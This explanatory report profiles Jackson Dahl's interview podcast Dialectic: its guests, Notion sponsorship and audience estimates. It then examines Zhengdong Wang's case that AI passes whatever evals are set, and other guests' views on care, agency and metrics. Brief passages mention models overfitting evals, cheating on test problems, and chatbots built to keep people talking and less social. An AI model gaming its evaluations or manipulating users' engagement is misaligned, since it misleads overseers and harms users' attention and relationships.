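# Dialectic, Jackson Dahl's interview podcast, and the views of AI aired on it

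## The show, its host, its guests and its audience

*Dialectic* is a long-form interview podcast that Jackson Dahl makes and hosts. In its feed, Dahl describes the show as "conversational portraits of original people, across technology, media, business, and creativity". A typical episode is one conversation of about two hours with a founder, designer, writer or investor. AI comes up often because many of these people build with it, invest in it or wonder how it will affect their craft, but it is not the purpose of the show.

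The first episode, with the machine-learning consultant Jason Liu, came out on 18 November 2024. By 27 May 2026 Dahl had released 47 episodes, about one every twelve days. The numbering had reached 53 by about July 2026, when Dahl wrote up a conversation with the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang in *AI's Reluctant Believer*.

The first 47 episodes have a median running time of two hours and five minutes, based on the lists in MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Dialectic* and on CastFox, a podcast-analytics site. The shortest, at 58 minutes, is a conversation with the designer Reggie James on stage at a festival in California. The longest, at three hours and nine minutes, is with Alex Danco, a writer and product director at the e-commerce company Shopify. Danco recommends it as a starter guide to his worldview on *Podcast*, a page on his website.

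Dahl divides each conversation into timed chapters. For most episodes he also publishes a full transcript on the show's website, with links to the books, essays and talks mentioned. The show began as audio only. Dahl announced the move to video in his newsletter on 20 August 2025, with the episode on the investor Cyan Banister. In March 2026 he tried a second format, Independent Study, in which listeners hear an essay by a past or future guest instead of an interview. The first was "Body Futurism" by Toby Shorin, a researcher who had appeared in episode 7. It lasts 34 minutes, and Dahl called it an experiment he might or might not repeat.

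Two terms recur in the show's conversations about AI. A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on these models. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

The chapter titles give a rough measure of how much the show discusses AI. Of the 48 episodes numbered 1 to 47 and 53, at least 17 have a chapter with AI, AGI or language models in its title. About half of those 17 concern writing, design or originality. Liu, for instance, explained how he dictates everything he writes and has a language model edit it. Others range from AI therapy to what AI might do for the middle class. Nine episodes in a row, from late January to mid-May 2026, have no chapter with AI in its title, although in one of them Nicholas Thompson, the chief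 executive of *The Atlantic*, discussed the future of words in an age of AI.

### The host

Before the podcast, Dahl worked for the investor Chris Sacca toward the end of Lowercase Capital, the venture firm through which Sacca backed Twitter, Uber and Instagram early on. Dahl also worked at 100 Thieves, a gaming company. He interviewed Sacca in November 2025, introducing him to newsletter readers as "my former boss". A month earlier he had interviewed Gabe Whaley, head of the art collective MSCHF, with whom he had done a small collaboration while at 100 Thieves.

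In December 2025, thirteen months after the first episode, Dahl told listeners that he was now working on Dialectic full-time.

Dahl is open about knowing many of his guests. In his notes, he calls Liu a friend, describes the investor Michael Dempsey as a friend of nearly a decade, and mentions that he has known Alex Zhang, who runs the creative side of a Utah ski resort, for ten years. The notes are admiring throughout, and many end with the hope that the listener will come away inspired. "Portrait" is a fair word for the result, and listeners probably won't hear Dahl cross-examine a guest's claims about AI.

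### The guests

Episodes 1 to 47, together with episode 53, feature 49 different people. Two episodes had a pair of guests, and the essayist Henrik Karlsson came on twice. If each person counts once, under the occupation that Dahl puts first or stresses most in his notes, the list as of about July 2026 (without episodes 48 to 52) divides like this:

| Main occupation | Number | Guests |
|---|---|---|
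| Writers and media people | 20 | Ava, Toby Shorin, Eugene Wei, Nabeel Qureshi, Alex Danco, Tom Morgan, Henrik Karlsson, Yancey Strickler, Nadia Asparouhova, Tamara Winter, Maxwell Meyer, Billy Oppenheimer, David Senra, John Coogan, Jordi Hays, Brie Wolfson, Celine Nguyen, Mario Gabriele, Nicholas Thompson, Nicole Seah |
| Founders, designers and engineers | 15 | Jason Liu, Dan Romero, Tina He, Steph Ango, Jacob Horne, Che-Wei Wang, Taylor Levy, Anjan Katta, Geoffrey Litt, Linus Lee, Reggie James, Mackenzie Burnett, Ryo Lu, Charles Broskoski, Paul Scherer |
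| Investors | 9 | Michael Dempsey, Chris Paik, Josh Wolfe, D.A. Wallach, Cyan Banister, Chris Sacca, Molly Mielke McCarthy, Andrew Reed, Jared Weinstein |
| Artists and cultural producers | 3 | Alex Zhang, Gabe Whaley, Trevor McFedries |
| Academics | 1 | C. Thi Nguyen |
| AI researchers | 1 | Zhengdong Wang |
| AI policy | 0 | |

Some of these placements are arguable. Strickler co-founded Kickstarter and is listed with the writers only because Dahl calls him a writer first. Wallach is a musician as well as a biotech investor. At least ten of the twenty people in the first row also work for technology companies, have founded them or invest in them, so the row looks more detached from the technology business than it is. These include Danco, who is at Shopify; Winter, an editor at the publishing arm of the payments company Stripe; and Gabriele and Seah, who are at venture funds. Moving such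 people to other rows would change the top of the table a good deal but not the bottom rows.

Those bottom rows matter most for judging how much weight the show's views of AI deserve. One of the 49 guests does AI research for a living and, by Dahl's account, none works on AI policy. The guests whose backgrounds come closest to government are Weinstein, who was George W. Bush's personal aide in the White House, and Burnett, who researched climate security at Stanford before starting a company that makes accounting software for farms. Banister, an investor, was an early backer of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, but that connection is financial rather than technical.

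Somewhat more guests, five in all, build things on models that other companies train. Liu advises companies on systems in which a language model looks up documents before it answers. Lee builds and researches AI tools inside Thrive Capital, a venture firm. Lu is head of design at Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, and Wolfson had recently joined the same company to run what it calls employee experience. Scherer is building an AI friend. For comparison, at least five guests came from cryptocurrency projects, most of them in the show's first few months.

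The guests who talk about AI on Dialectic usually use it, build products or have money in the sector. They often have first-hand knowledge of craft and daily work, but nearly all of them are informed outsiders on how fast the models will improve or what could go wrong with them. Meyer, who edits a magazine that favours technology and capitalism, is one such outsider, and his views on concentrated power need a different kind of checking from Wang's views on research.

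### Who pays for it

The notes for the first thirteen episodes have no sponsor message. Hampton, a private membership club for company founders, appears as "Dialectic's First Partner" in MyPodcastData's copy of the notes for episode 14, from 21 April 2025. Its advertisements ran through at least episode 21, in June. They offered founders a peer group, events and retreats, and later a survey of how members worth between $1 million and $100 million handle their money. The notes for episodes 23 to 33 list no sponsor.

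On 18 December 2025, Notion took over as the show's presenter, a larger role than Hampton's. Notion makes software in which teams keep their documents, notes and projects. Dahl spent the opening minutes of episode 34 on the announcement. In his notes, he credits Notion's support for letting him go full-time but does not give a figure for it.

The company also sells AI. From March to May 2026, the sponsor message promoted Notion's "custom agents", programs that carry out recurring office tasks across a team's software. The message ran with several episodes that have no chapter on AI. Notion made Dahl's full-time work on the podcast possible, and it has a commercial interest in listeners adopting AI agents.

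Several ties between Notion and the guests are visible in the notes, mostly because Dahl reports them himself:

- Akshay Kothari, a co-founder of Notion, introduced Dahl to Scherer. Kothari is also a personal investor in Scherer's company, Eigen, which had yet to launch a product publicly when the episode came out in May 2026.
- Lee, Lu and Mielke McCarthy all once worked at Notion. Lu was the guest on the episode that announced the sponsorship.
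- Wolfson, a guest in January 2026, co-wrote a magazine profile of Notion that Dahl has linked next to the sponsor message. She has also worked with Scherer.
- Dahl has appeared in a Notion feature on Instagram, and he built the show's present website in Notion.

The Eigen case is the most direct of these, because a co-founder of the sponsor made the introduction and stood to gain if the guest's company did well. Dahl gave a second reason for the booking, that so many people he respected, including Wolfson, were impressed by Scherer. The former employees are weaker evidence. Lee appeared in August 2025, four months before the sponsorship began, and software designers in San Francisco and New York move among a fairly small set of companies. Lu, Wolfson and Mielke McCarthy had all worked at Stripe, which does not sponsor the show.

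In February 2025, introducing Ango, who runs the note-taking company Obsidian, Dahl wrote that he relied on Obsidian for his research. Since the sponsorship began, Notion has been listed in the show notes as the place where he compiles it. None of this is evidence that Notion picks guests or shapes questions, though show notes would be unlikely to contain such evidence. The ties are best treated as interests to keep in mind.

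### Who listens

The size of the audience is hard to establish. In June 2026 CastFox put it at 6,300 to 32,000 listeners per episode within about thirty days of release. That number comes from a model, and the page shows enough of the inputs to work out roughly how it behaves. CastFox starts from the show's place in the business-podcast charts of five countries and attaches a range of listeners to each place:

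| Country | Place in business chart | Listeners CastFox assigns per month |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 138 | 5,000 to 30,000 |
| Spain | 149 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| New Zealand | 63 | 3,000 to 10,000 |
| Ireland | 84 | 3,000 to 10,000 |
| South Africa | 165 | 500 to 3,000 |

The five ranges add up to 12,500–63,000, which rounds to the monthly reach CastFox reports. The per-episode figure is half of that.

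Each step of this estimate is shaky. Dialectic ranked 138th among business podcasts in Canada, but converting that rank into a number of listeners is a guess, which is why the top of the Canadian range is six times the bottom. The list omits the United States, where most of the guests work, so the total includes no American listeners. CastFox also reports that 48% of the audience is Canadian, which would be surprising for an American technology podcast, but it calculates that share from the same estimates (30,000 out of 63,000).

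The page also has simpler errors. It gives the release schedule as about two episodes a week, roughly three times the real pace, and it gives a count of 44 episodes next to a list of 48 items. The true audience could be well above or below the range. The charts do indicate that the show had enough of a following to place in several smaller countries.

Dahl gives no download figures in his show notes or newsletter posts, and the direct counts that exist are partial. On Castbox, one of the smaller podcast apps, *Dialectic* had 31 subscribers and 262 plays across 40 episodes in March 2026. Twelve posts in Dahl's newsletter between July and November 2025 drew between 2 and 32 likes each. Eleven of them each presented a single episode, and the twelfth, a list of 25 lessons from the first 25 episodes, got the most likes. Neither set of figures can be scaled up to a total, because nobody outside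 the show knows what share of its listeners use Castbox or read the newsletter. A count from Dahl, YouTube or Notion would be better evidence.

The show's sponsors give some indication of who listens, though not of how many people do. Hampton sells to company founders and Notion sells to office teams, and both presumably expected to reach those customers through the show.

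## The view that AI progress will continue wherever success can be measured

Zhengdong Wang, the one AI researcher among the show's guests, makes the strongest case on *Dialectic* that AI will keep improving quickly. Dahl introduces him only as an AI researcher in London, but Wang's *2024 letter* (2024), one of his long annual essays, describes how he helped build Mariner, a Google DeepMind program that operates a web browser for its user. One Percent Rule's *Optimism on AI*, which quotes his letter for 2025, still places him there. He knows the research first-hand, but his employer benefits when people believe forecasts like his.

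His argument needs two terms. Scaling means improving AI models by using more computing power, or "compute", and more data. An eval, short for evaluation, is a test with a score, which researchers use to measure what a model can do or to train it to do better. The argument then runs:

1. Scaling has kept working for about fifteen years, through several moments when it seemed to have run out.
2. Models come to pass whatever good eval researchers set for them. Wang's phrase for this is "the model does the eval".
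3. Research therefore comes down to choosing evals, and everything after that is raising a number.
4. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, is one more search of the same kind.
5. A slowdown would therefore be stranger than continued progress.

### The compute theory of everything

Dahl credits the phrase "compute theory of everything" to Wang's 2025 letter. *The Compute Theory of Everything*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, credits it to Samuel Albanie's *Reflections on 2025* (2025). Albanie, who works on evals, recommends Wang's writing on the theory and recalls discussing it with colleagues for many hours, so the phrase may already have been in common use.

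The theory holds that AI advances at about the pace at which researchers get faster computers, and that clever design matters less than designers tend to believe. Albanie traces it to the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1976 Moravec compared the human optic nerve, which performs about ten billion edge-detecting operations a second, with the computers then at Stanford, and found that the computers fell short by a factor of more than a million. In 1998 he estimated that human-level thought would take about 100 million MIPS (one MIPS is a million instructions a second) and predicted affordable machines of that power in the 2020s. He blamed weak hardware for the field's slow progress from about 1960 to 1990, when a typical AI researcher had roughly 1 MIPS to work with because budgets kept individual machines small while the number of researchers grew. The computer scientist Rich Sutton gave the idea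 its best-known form in 2019 in "The Bitter Lesson", where he argued that general methods of search and learning, given enough compute, beat systems into which experts have built their own knowledge.

Wang's letter combines several trends. Erdscribe's *2025 Letter*, a third-party summary, lists them: the length of task that AI can handle doubles every seven months, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year for fifteen years, and chips have improved exponentially for fifty. The summary wrongly dates Sutton's essay to the 1970s, so its details need checking elsewhere. For task length, Albanie cites METR, a nonprofit evaluator that times skilled people on software tasks and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. By Albanie's account, the best model managed about 5 minutes in early 2024 and 4 hours 49 minutes in late 2025, with wide error margins. That is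 nearly six doublings in about two years, or one every four months, compared with every seven months in Erdscribe's list.

Wang also extends the trend into the past. The blog post *2025 letter by Zhengdong Wang* quotes a passage where he follows the economist Herbert Simon and treats firms as information processors, whose unit costs fall predictably as they produce more. On that view, the history of computing might start four hundred years ago with the joint-stock company. This is weak evidence, since nobody has a unit for comparing a trading company with a transistor.

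The fifteen-year trend is firmer, but it depends on investors, who may at some point decline to pay for it. At 4.5-fold growth a year, training compute increases about 1,800-fold in five years. Chips that double in performance every two years would account for less than a sixfold increase. The remaining factor of about 300 has to come from buying more chips, running them for longer or designing them specifically for AI.

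Wang answers objections of this type in the *2024 letter* by treating Moore's law, the doubling of transistor density every two years, as a target that Gordon Moore set and engineers met by whatever means they could find. People keep the trend going by changing methods. When processor clock speeds stopped rising, chipmakers put several processing cores on a chip, and when bigger training runs became too expensive, laboratories had models do more computation before answering. This is a fair description of the past decade, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any new source of improvement counts as the old trend continuing.

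### The model does the eval

Researchers need a target for their compute, and most of the *2024 letter* is about how they choose one. Wang explains the difficulty with a parable. A researcher wants to know which of two models is better. His company wants a higher share price, but he can't release every version and wait for the market to react, so he uses scores on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, which he can get by morning. He picks the model full of Wikipedia facts, and the public finds it boring.

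Wang says real evals have the same weakness. They are imperfect because they have to be legible, meaning that everyone interprets a score the same way, and fast enough to guide daily decisions. His main example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that laboratories treated as a measure of language understanding. One question asks which of four meals requires the most land to produce. A model could keep improving on such questions without understanding language any better, which researchers call overfitting to the eval.

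Wang therefore predicts that "we will achieve every evaluation we can state" and that AI will fall short on "every capability we struggle to state". His examples of such capabilities include writing a novel that becomes a classic and reaching a legal judgement that the public trusts. Borrowing from Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, he adds that AI is best suited to problems with a vast number of combinations to search, a clear objective, and plenty of data or a good simulator.

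Mathematics meets those conditions better than almost any other field. Software such as Lean checks every step of a formal proof, so a model can get exact feedback on its work. In July 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reasons in a formal language, came one point short of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes that systems based on language models reached gold in July 2025 and that AI co-authored new proofs the same year. The other half of the prediction also has some support. Wang noted that OpenAI's o1 improved greatly on the earlier GPT-4o in mathematics, code and the hard sciences, while its scores in AP English, an American school exam, barely changed.

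However, a precisely stated question can still take a long time to answer. P versus NP asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. The question is exact, but it was still open in early December 2026. Some of Wang's dates were also too early. In December 2024 he suggested, half in jest, that in 2025 models might pass every measurable test then under discussion, including dexterous robots. Eighteen months later Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said that grasping objects and applying the right force remained extremely hard for models. His interview appeared in Chinese as Z Finance's *对话Gemini负责人* (2026).

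Paid work is harder to score than a proof, but researchers have found ways to do it. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, for which they gave AI agents real paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. This comparison gives a usable score even though no formula defines good freelance work. If Wang is right, models need only such a score to get better at the work.

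*The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, an RLHF Book lecture on how labs test models, describes popular benchmarks as reflections of the training practices of their time. If so, the evals that everyone watches will tend to be ones that current methods are about to pass. This is one reason to discount Wang's rule a little, because "the model does the eval" will seem more reliable than it is.

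A model can also score highly and still have odd gaps in its abilities. In an imagined argument in the *2024 letter*, a sceptic points out that some models of the time could solve hard mathematics problems but failed to identify 9.11 as less than 9.9. An optimist replies that researchers can add the question to the eval, and the next model will get it right.

That reply works for gaps that somebody has noticed. Anyone deciding whether to leave a model unsupervised has to worry about the others.

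The gaps also follow a pattern. In the 1998 paper that MBI Deep Dives quotes, Moravec pictured AI as a flood rising over a landscape of human skills, with chess and theorem proving in the foothills and hand-eye coordination among the peaks. AI's Olympiad medals and the trouble with grasping that Vinyals describes still fit that picture fairly well.

### Choosing evals and recursive self-improvement

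If models can pass whatever test people set, setting the test becomes the valuable work. Wang wrote in 2024 that AI researchers are arguably doing research only when they choose the evaluation, and the rest of the time are "just optimizing a number". In 2026 he described models to Dahl as a laser that solves whatever people focus it on.

Good evals are getting harder to make. Albanie compares the work to marking exams at two in the morning, when a wrong answer is quick to mark but a correct answer by an unfamiliar method forces the marker to stop and think. As models become more general, evaluators need every kind of expert, including poets to judge poetry and engineers to judge code. In ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained*, the guests describe laboratories that have turned from undergraduates to PhDs to specialists to write questions, and whose models now catch the specialists'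 mistakes. Wang seems right about which work is scarce, but the same shortage could slow progress if nobody can write the evals that the next models need.

He thinks the problem remains even with recursive self-improvement, which he calls "just some kind of meta-search". Models would search through ways of building models much as they search for proofs, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a better model. In 2024, when AI was generating a quarter of Google's new code, he had already remarked that Gemini was in a sense improving itself. *From AGI to ASI*, a report by other DeepMind researchers that the newsletter Sensemaker summarises, gives the process a larger role, listing it among four possible paths from human-level AI to systems that outperform large, well-coordinated groups of experts.

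In the *2024 letter*, Wang argued that such a search had limits. He expected models to soon master RE-Bench, a November 2024 eval of AI research tasks such as running a scaling study. But he doubted that anyone could explain how researchers had first thought of applying scaling laws to AI. He also predicted much confusion about whether a model was automating research or only speeding up a researcher's rote work, as a calculator does.

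This is in tension with Wang's claim that once an eval is chosen, all that remains is to raise a number. A researcher who knows which number to raise can still need a new method to raise it, and Wang himself says people struggle to explain where such ideas come from.

Separately, Hassabis, who runs the laboratory, does not expect models that improve themselves through code and text alone to reach AGI, according to AI科技大本营's *现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”面对核心团队被挖，谷歌DeepMind掌门人的回应挺硬* (2026), a Chinese account of a conversation in June. His reason is that intelligence has to understand the physical world.

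These doubts do not undermine Wang's claim that a slowdown would be stranger than continued progress, because the claim does not depend on self-improvement taking off. Clark's list of results runs from the bar exam in March 2023 to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that found previously unknown flaws in software. Where work can be scored, progress is more likely to continue than to slow. Wang's case is weaker for the invention of new methods, which is harder to score.

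### Move 37, AGI and private tests

Wang's view of creativity also rests on search. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game astonished professional players. Wang suspects the move looks like genius only to people who have not done the search, and would seem fairly obvious to someone who had looked at all the millions of alternatives. He expects the same brute-force creativity to reach office work and eventually invention.

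This is too simple an account of AlphaGo. Go has far more possible positions than any computer could examine, so the program used neural networks to pick out promising moves and searched ahead from those. The networks had learned partly from human games and partly from games AlphaGo played against itself. Most of Wang's point could still hold if the training itself counts as a very large search and the program's "intuition" as its result. But search can find surprising moves in Go because every game ends with a winner, which shows whether the moves worked, and inventors often have no comparable test.

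AGI is another target without an agreed score. In his 2023 letter, Wang predicted that people would build a machine they agree is AGI before they agree on a definition, and he told Dahl that defining it might be hopeless. Definitions exist, but people don't agree on one. *From AGI to ASI*, for example, takes AGI to be roughly the general cognitive ability of one person. According to Z Finance, Vinyals thinks many people would have called today's models AGI if they had seen them seven years ago, but he thinks the models lack the ability to keep learning from experience.

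The *2024 letter* gives a clearer example: ARC-AGI, a puzzle test that François Chollet presented as a measure of progress toward general intelligence. AI enthusiasts dismissed the test as narrow while models did badly on it, then embraced it once OpenAI's o3 beat the human level. By then, Chollet was reminding everyone that passing the test did not mean AGI. If people shift their standards in both directions like this, they may find it no easier to agree on whether a machine is AGI than to agree on a definition of the term.

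Wang became convinced slowly, through private tests. Over five years, he gave models problems he knew well enough to recognise cheating, and his predictions kept turning out wrong. In one case, described in Erdscribe, he gave an agent in a simulated world a thousand times more compute, and it moved so smoothly that he suspected a bug. Albanie had a similar shock in 2021, when a simple system with far more training compute overtook the computer-vision designs he had spent months on. He thinks every engineer has to go through this in a field they know too well to be easily impressed.

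Private tests have an advantage over public benchmarks, whose answers can leak into training data. But outsiders cannot check them, and people remember surprising results better than expected ones. The tests help explain Wang's confidence but give other people less reason to share it.

### Tasks and jobs

Wang does not conclude from this that jobs will disappear. He told Dahl that automating the tasks does not automate the job. Employers have struggled to assess performance since the pyramids were built, even though they could count rocks then. Each time a tool takes over the part of a job that people can specify, the job shifts towards what is left, such as judgement or the joy someone brings to colleagues. This follows from his account of evals, because if models master what people can specify, people will still do the work they cannot specify.

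Vlad Feinberg, who leads the first stage of Gemini's training, says in CSDN's *40天不睡、5人死磕，DeepMind主管爆Gemini大战DeepSeek惨烈内幕* that even if a model knows every legal precedent, a person who can lose a licence still has to sign, because nobody can disbar a model.

The Remote Labor Index can test only part of this. Agents have to deliver whole freelance projects, which are bigger than single tasks but smaller than most jobs. A high score would show that AI can automate more than small tasks within someone else's project. The index does not cover finding clients, deciding what is worth commissioning, or answering for the result a year later. Duties like these may make up most of a salaried employee's job.

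Freelancers who live by such projects are more exposed, because they can lose that income to a cheaper agent even if nobody automates the rest of the work. Clark quotes *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a paper which argues that automation "commoditizes anything that can be measured" and removes the wage premium from prestigious work once its feedback loops are digital. A job could therefore re-form as Wang expects but pay much less than before. Records of employment and pay in the occupations that the index samples would show whether that is happening, since a score for finished projects measures neither.

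## The view that AI should leave judgement and care with people

Wang expects jobs to re-form around the work that nobody can specify. Several other guests ask how AI affects the people who do that work. They judge a tool by whether it strengthens or weakens its users' agency, attention and craft. This is the most common view of AI on the show, and it does not depend on progress stalling, since a model could pass every eval and still leave its users worse at thinking.

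Technologists often use "agency" to mean a readiness to act without waiting for permission. C. Thi Nguyen, a philosopher at the University of Utah who studies games and metrics, explains an older sense in Dialectic's *C. Thi Nguyen* (2026). In that sense, an agent considers reasons, chooses based on them, and acts. A literary agent acts on the client's reasons instead of her own, and an AI agent ought to do the same for its user. A tool can help people do more and still weaken their agency in this older sense, if they end up acting on reasons they would not have chosen.

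### Slop and care

Nabeel Qureshi, a writer and company founder who spent nearly a decade at the software firm Palantir, supplied the view's slogan, "The opposite of slop is care." It is the title of the opening chapter in Dialectic's *Nabeel S. Qureshi* (2025). Slop is media or work that someone produces in quantity without caring about the person who receives it. Your Daily Eko's *Slop vs. care*, a listener's summary of the episode, adds that slop has no connection to a tradition, while careful work has intention, surprise and a human presence.

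People published slop long before language models existed, and a person can use a model with care. According to Your Daily Eko, Qureshi divides creative work into generating ideas, which AI excels at, and selecting among them, which takes taste. A writer who asks a model for forty opening paragraphs, reads them all properly and keeps one has taken care, unlike a website that publishes all forty.

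But generating drafts takes less effort every year and reading them carefully does not, so people are increasingly tempted to skim. People also have to develop the taste to judge drafts. Qureshi counts practice among the things that AI cannot take over, and Nguyen told Dahl that people acquire taste in something like jazz through long exposure to many examples. Someone who begins a career by choosing among a model's drafts gets the exposure without much of the practice. Researchers could test whether that is enough to develop taste by comparing trainees who write their own drafts with trainees who only choose.

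Whether an AI can care depends on what "care" means. A model that checks every footnote in a report has done careful work, whether or not anything matters to it, and that is enough for most readers of reports. Friends also want to matter to each other, so the AI friend discussed below is a harder case.

### Tools that people can reshape

Geoffrey Litt, then a researcher at the independent lab Ink & Switch, came on the show in June 2025. His subject is malleable software, which ordinary users can reshape for their own needs, "like clay" in the words of Imbue's *Malleable software and human agency*. His later talk, *Malleable software*, compares most programs to a rented flat whose tenant cannot move the walls. For years the obstacle to malleable software was that few people could write code. Now that AI writes it, Litt wants founders to treat users as co-authors who understand their own needs,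 according to Dialectic's *Geoffrey Litt*.

Litt uses two images to distinguish kinds of tools. An avocado slicer does one job and requires no skill, while a chef's knife takes practice but can cut almost anything. The "nightmare bicycle", which Litt borrows from the education researcher Andrea diSessa, has a button for gravel, a button for hills and so on, because its designer thought numbered gears would confuse people. Every button works, but the rider never learns what a gear does and doesn't know what to press on a surface the designer didn't anticipate.

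AI could produce either kind of tool. If someone describes an app and a model builds it, the software fits their needs, but they may understand it no better than the rider understands the bicycle. Litt lets the model write everything in side projects, where the stakes are lower. At work he reviews the code, keeps the model to small steps and makes sure he follows the logic of each one.

His reason is that the AI often doesn't know what the person wants, and the person often doesn't know what the AI has just done. In the talk he runs several coding agents from a task board, where a card turns red when an agent needs a decision from him, and he says reviewing their work is now the bottleneck. He would like AI to explain its work as thoroughly as a president's briefing book, with simulations to play with. People need to know enough to direct AI, which is a good practical reason for them to keep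 doing some work that it can do. This reason will weaken if models become better than people at checking the models' work.

Renting also has advantages that Litt's comparison leaves out. A landlord repairs the boiler, and a software company fixes security holes its customers never knew about. Litt admires spreadsheets because one can start as a few typed numbers and grow until a whole business runs on it, but that business may depend on a file that only one employee understands. Litt also has a professional interest in malleable software. He joined Notion in September 2025, three months before it began to sponsor the show, and he calls its approach one of the most promising.

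Linus Lee of Thrive Capital told Dahl that technology can amplify or diminish people's agency. The Dialectic notes for his August 2025 episode distinguish "instrumental" from "engaged" interfaces. Roughly, people use an instrumental interface to get a result and an engaged one to take part in the work, as a pianist does at a piano. In his essay *Create things that come alive*, Lee counts writing, farming and roads as technology too. If he is right, the useful comparison is between one tool and another, since there is no natural state without tools to compare with life with AI.

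Nguyen's work on games helps explain when an instrumental tool does harm. He follows the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as voluntarily taking on unnecessary obstacles for the sake of struggling with them. A marathon runner could reach the finish sooner by taxi, but would not have run the marathon. Most people lose nothing of value when AI speeds up their tax return, but having it write a poem for them may remove their reason for writing one.

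The rule is harder to apply than it sounds, because people often discover what an activity is worth only by doing it. A beginner may take up rock climbing for exercise and find, after someone suggests paying attention to the feet, that the pleasure lies in delicate movement. If a tool had provided the exercise without the climbing, the beginner would have thought it a complete success. Some tasks are also both a chore and an exercise of judgement. Nguyen told Dahl that he would need willpower to grade ten more papers that night, but he also gave the long comments he writes on students' essays as an example of rich human judgement.

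### Value capture

Nguyen's main contribution is to explain how people come to want the wrong result. Value capture happens when someone with rich, developing values enters an institution that offers a simple version of them, usually a metric, and the simple version takes over. A student who went to university to learn starts to care about grades, or a podcaster who wanted ideas starts to care about subscribers. This happened to Nguyen in graduate school, where he absorbed the status rankings of philosophy journals and, according to 99% Invisible, became so bored with what he was writing that he nearly left the profession.

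One of his examples is a rating that the watchdog Charity Navigator long used, which measured how much of a charity's money passed through to its cause. He gives no figures, but two imaginary housing charities with $1 million each show how the rating can mislead:

| | Charity A | Charity B |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on staff | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Money left for housing | $950,000 | $750,000 |
| Rating | 95% | 75% |
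| Cost of housing one family | $19,000 | $10,000 |
| Families housed | 50 | 75 |

Charity B employs experts who know how to house a family for less, so it houses 50% more families than Charity A, but its rating is 20 points lower. Suppose B's director dismisses the experts to match A's rating, and B's costs become the same as A's. B's rating rises to 95%, and 25 fewer families get a home. So far the director has only responded to an incentive. Value capture is complete when she believes a high rating is what makes a charity good, and so no longer minds about the 25 families.

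Nguyen thinks the usual remedy for a metric like Charity Navigator's, finding a better one, often fails, and he takes his reasons from two historians. Theodore Porter argues that institutions make numbers portable by removing context. Nguyen's comments on an essay, for example, mean a lot to the student but little to a distant employer, while a letter grade means roughly the same to everyone and computers can average it. Lorraine Daston dates mechanical rules, which anyone can apply without judgement, to about 150 years before computing machines, when employers wanted to replace experts with cheaper workers. A metric that works everywhere therefore tends to leave out whatever takes local knowledge or expertise to see.

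Nguyen still sees value in measurement. He credits large-scale data with miracles such as antibiotics, whose success is easy to count. He also prefers a voting age of 18 to having officials judge each citizen's maturity, because he thinks the officials' biases would do more damage than an arbitrary line. His case is strongest for goods such as friendship or wisdom, which differ from person to person, and weaker for survival after an infection, where a count comes close to what people care about.

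### Evals as metrics

Nguyen's examples on the show come mainly from universities, charities and public health, but AI evals can be compared with them. Wang says an eval has to be legible and fast, and Porter finds much the same qualities in institutional numbers. If "the model does the eval", a laboratory that wants a helpful model will get one that scores well on its chosen measure of helpfulness. The model has no earlier, richer values to lose, so the people at risk of value capture are those who build it, buy it or read the leaderboard.

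Wang himself seems fairly well protected, since he already thinks evals miss whatever people struggle to state. Nguyen nearly agrees with him on that, but Wang thinks the next task is to write a better eval, while Nguyen doubts that anyone will find a better metric for goods that people would each count differently.

The Remote Labor Index makes Nguyen's position harder to defend. People judge the freelance projects, so the score reflects some of their judgement. It still leaves out a good deal, including their reasons and anything a client might have learned from working with a person. But evals like this can measure more of skilled work than an argument against mechanical rules would suggest.

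Nguyen also warns of "objectivity laundering", in which people make a value choice early and then hide it under calculation. Economists who weigh the costs and benefits of a project must decide how much less a future benefit counts than a present one. They can't settle that number by measurement, yet the final result looks objective. Choosing what goes into an eval is the same sort of decision.

When Dahl asked what he would tell the heads of technology companies, Nguyen said that every map leaves things out, so he would have them help people make a variety of maps instead of forcing one on everybody. For AI, that would mean evals from teachers, nurses and translators as well as from laboratories. The evals would still involve value choices, but buyers could at least see that there were alternatives.

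### What people may still value after AGI

Wang agrees with part of this. He told Dahl that a piece of writing can matter because its author spent "a part of my short and precious life" on it for the reader, "even if by some eval, it's worse". Friends who ask about his favourite ice cream want his answer, not a language model's choice of the best flavour. He doesn't expect people to run out of things to do, because better tools will let them write more fiction and pursue more obscure interests. He thinks AGI makes people ask sooner what they value.

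The writer Jasmine Sun drew a similar lesson from Go in episode 49. People kept playing after a machine beat the best human player, and Dahl reports that she takes this as a template for the rest of the AI age. Go supports the claim that people will still enjoy activities at which machines surpass them. It is weaker evidence about whether anyone will pay them for those activities, since most Go players were amateurs before AlphaGo and never earned anything from the game.

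Wang's argument works best where the reader cares who made the thing, as with a letter, a novel or a wedding speech. A patient who needs a scan read correctly has little reason to prefer a person who tries hard but is less accurate. The argument also requires readers to know whether someone spent an hour on a text or AI generated it in seconds, which they cannot tell without some record of how it was made. Dan Shipper, who hosted Litt in *Malleable software*, has built an app called Proof that tracks which parts of a document came from a person and which from AI.

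### An AI mutual friend

Paul Scherer, who was 22 when his episode came out in May 2026, wants to build AI for the part of life where care matters most. A co-founder of Notion has invested in his company, Eigen. Dahl says that many chatbots try to keep people talking and can make them less social, while Eigen's would be a "mutual friend" meant to deepen and widen its users' relationships with other people. Scherer's central influence is *Momo*, a 1973 German children's novel about a girl with a gift for listening.

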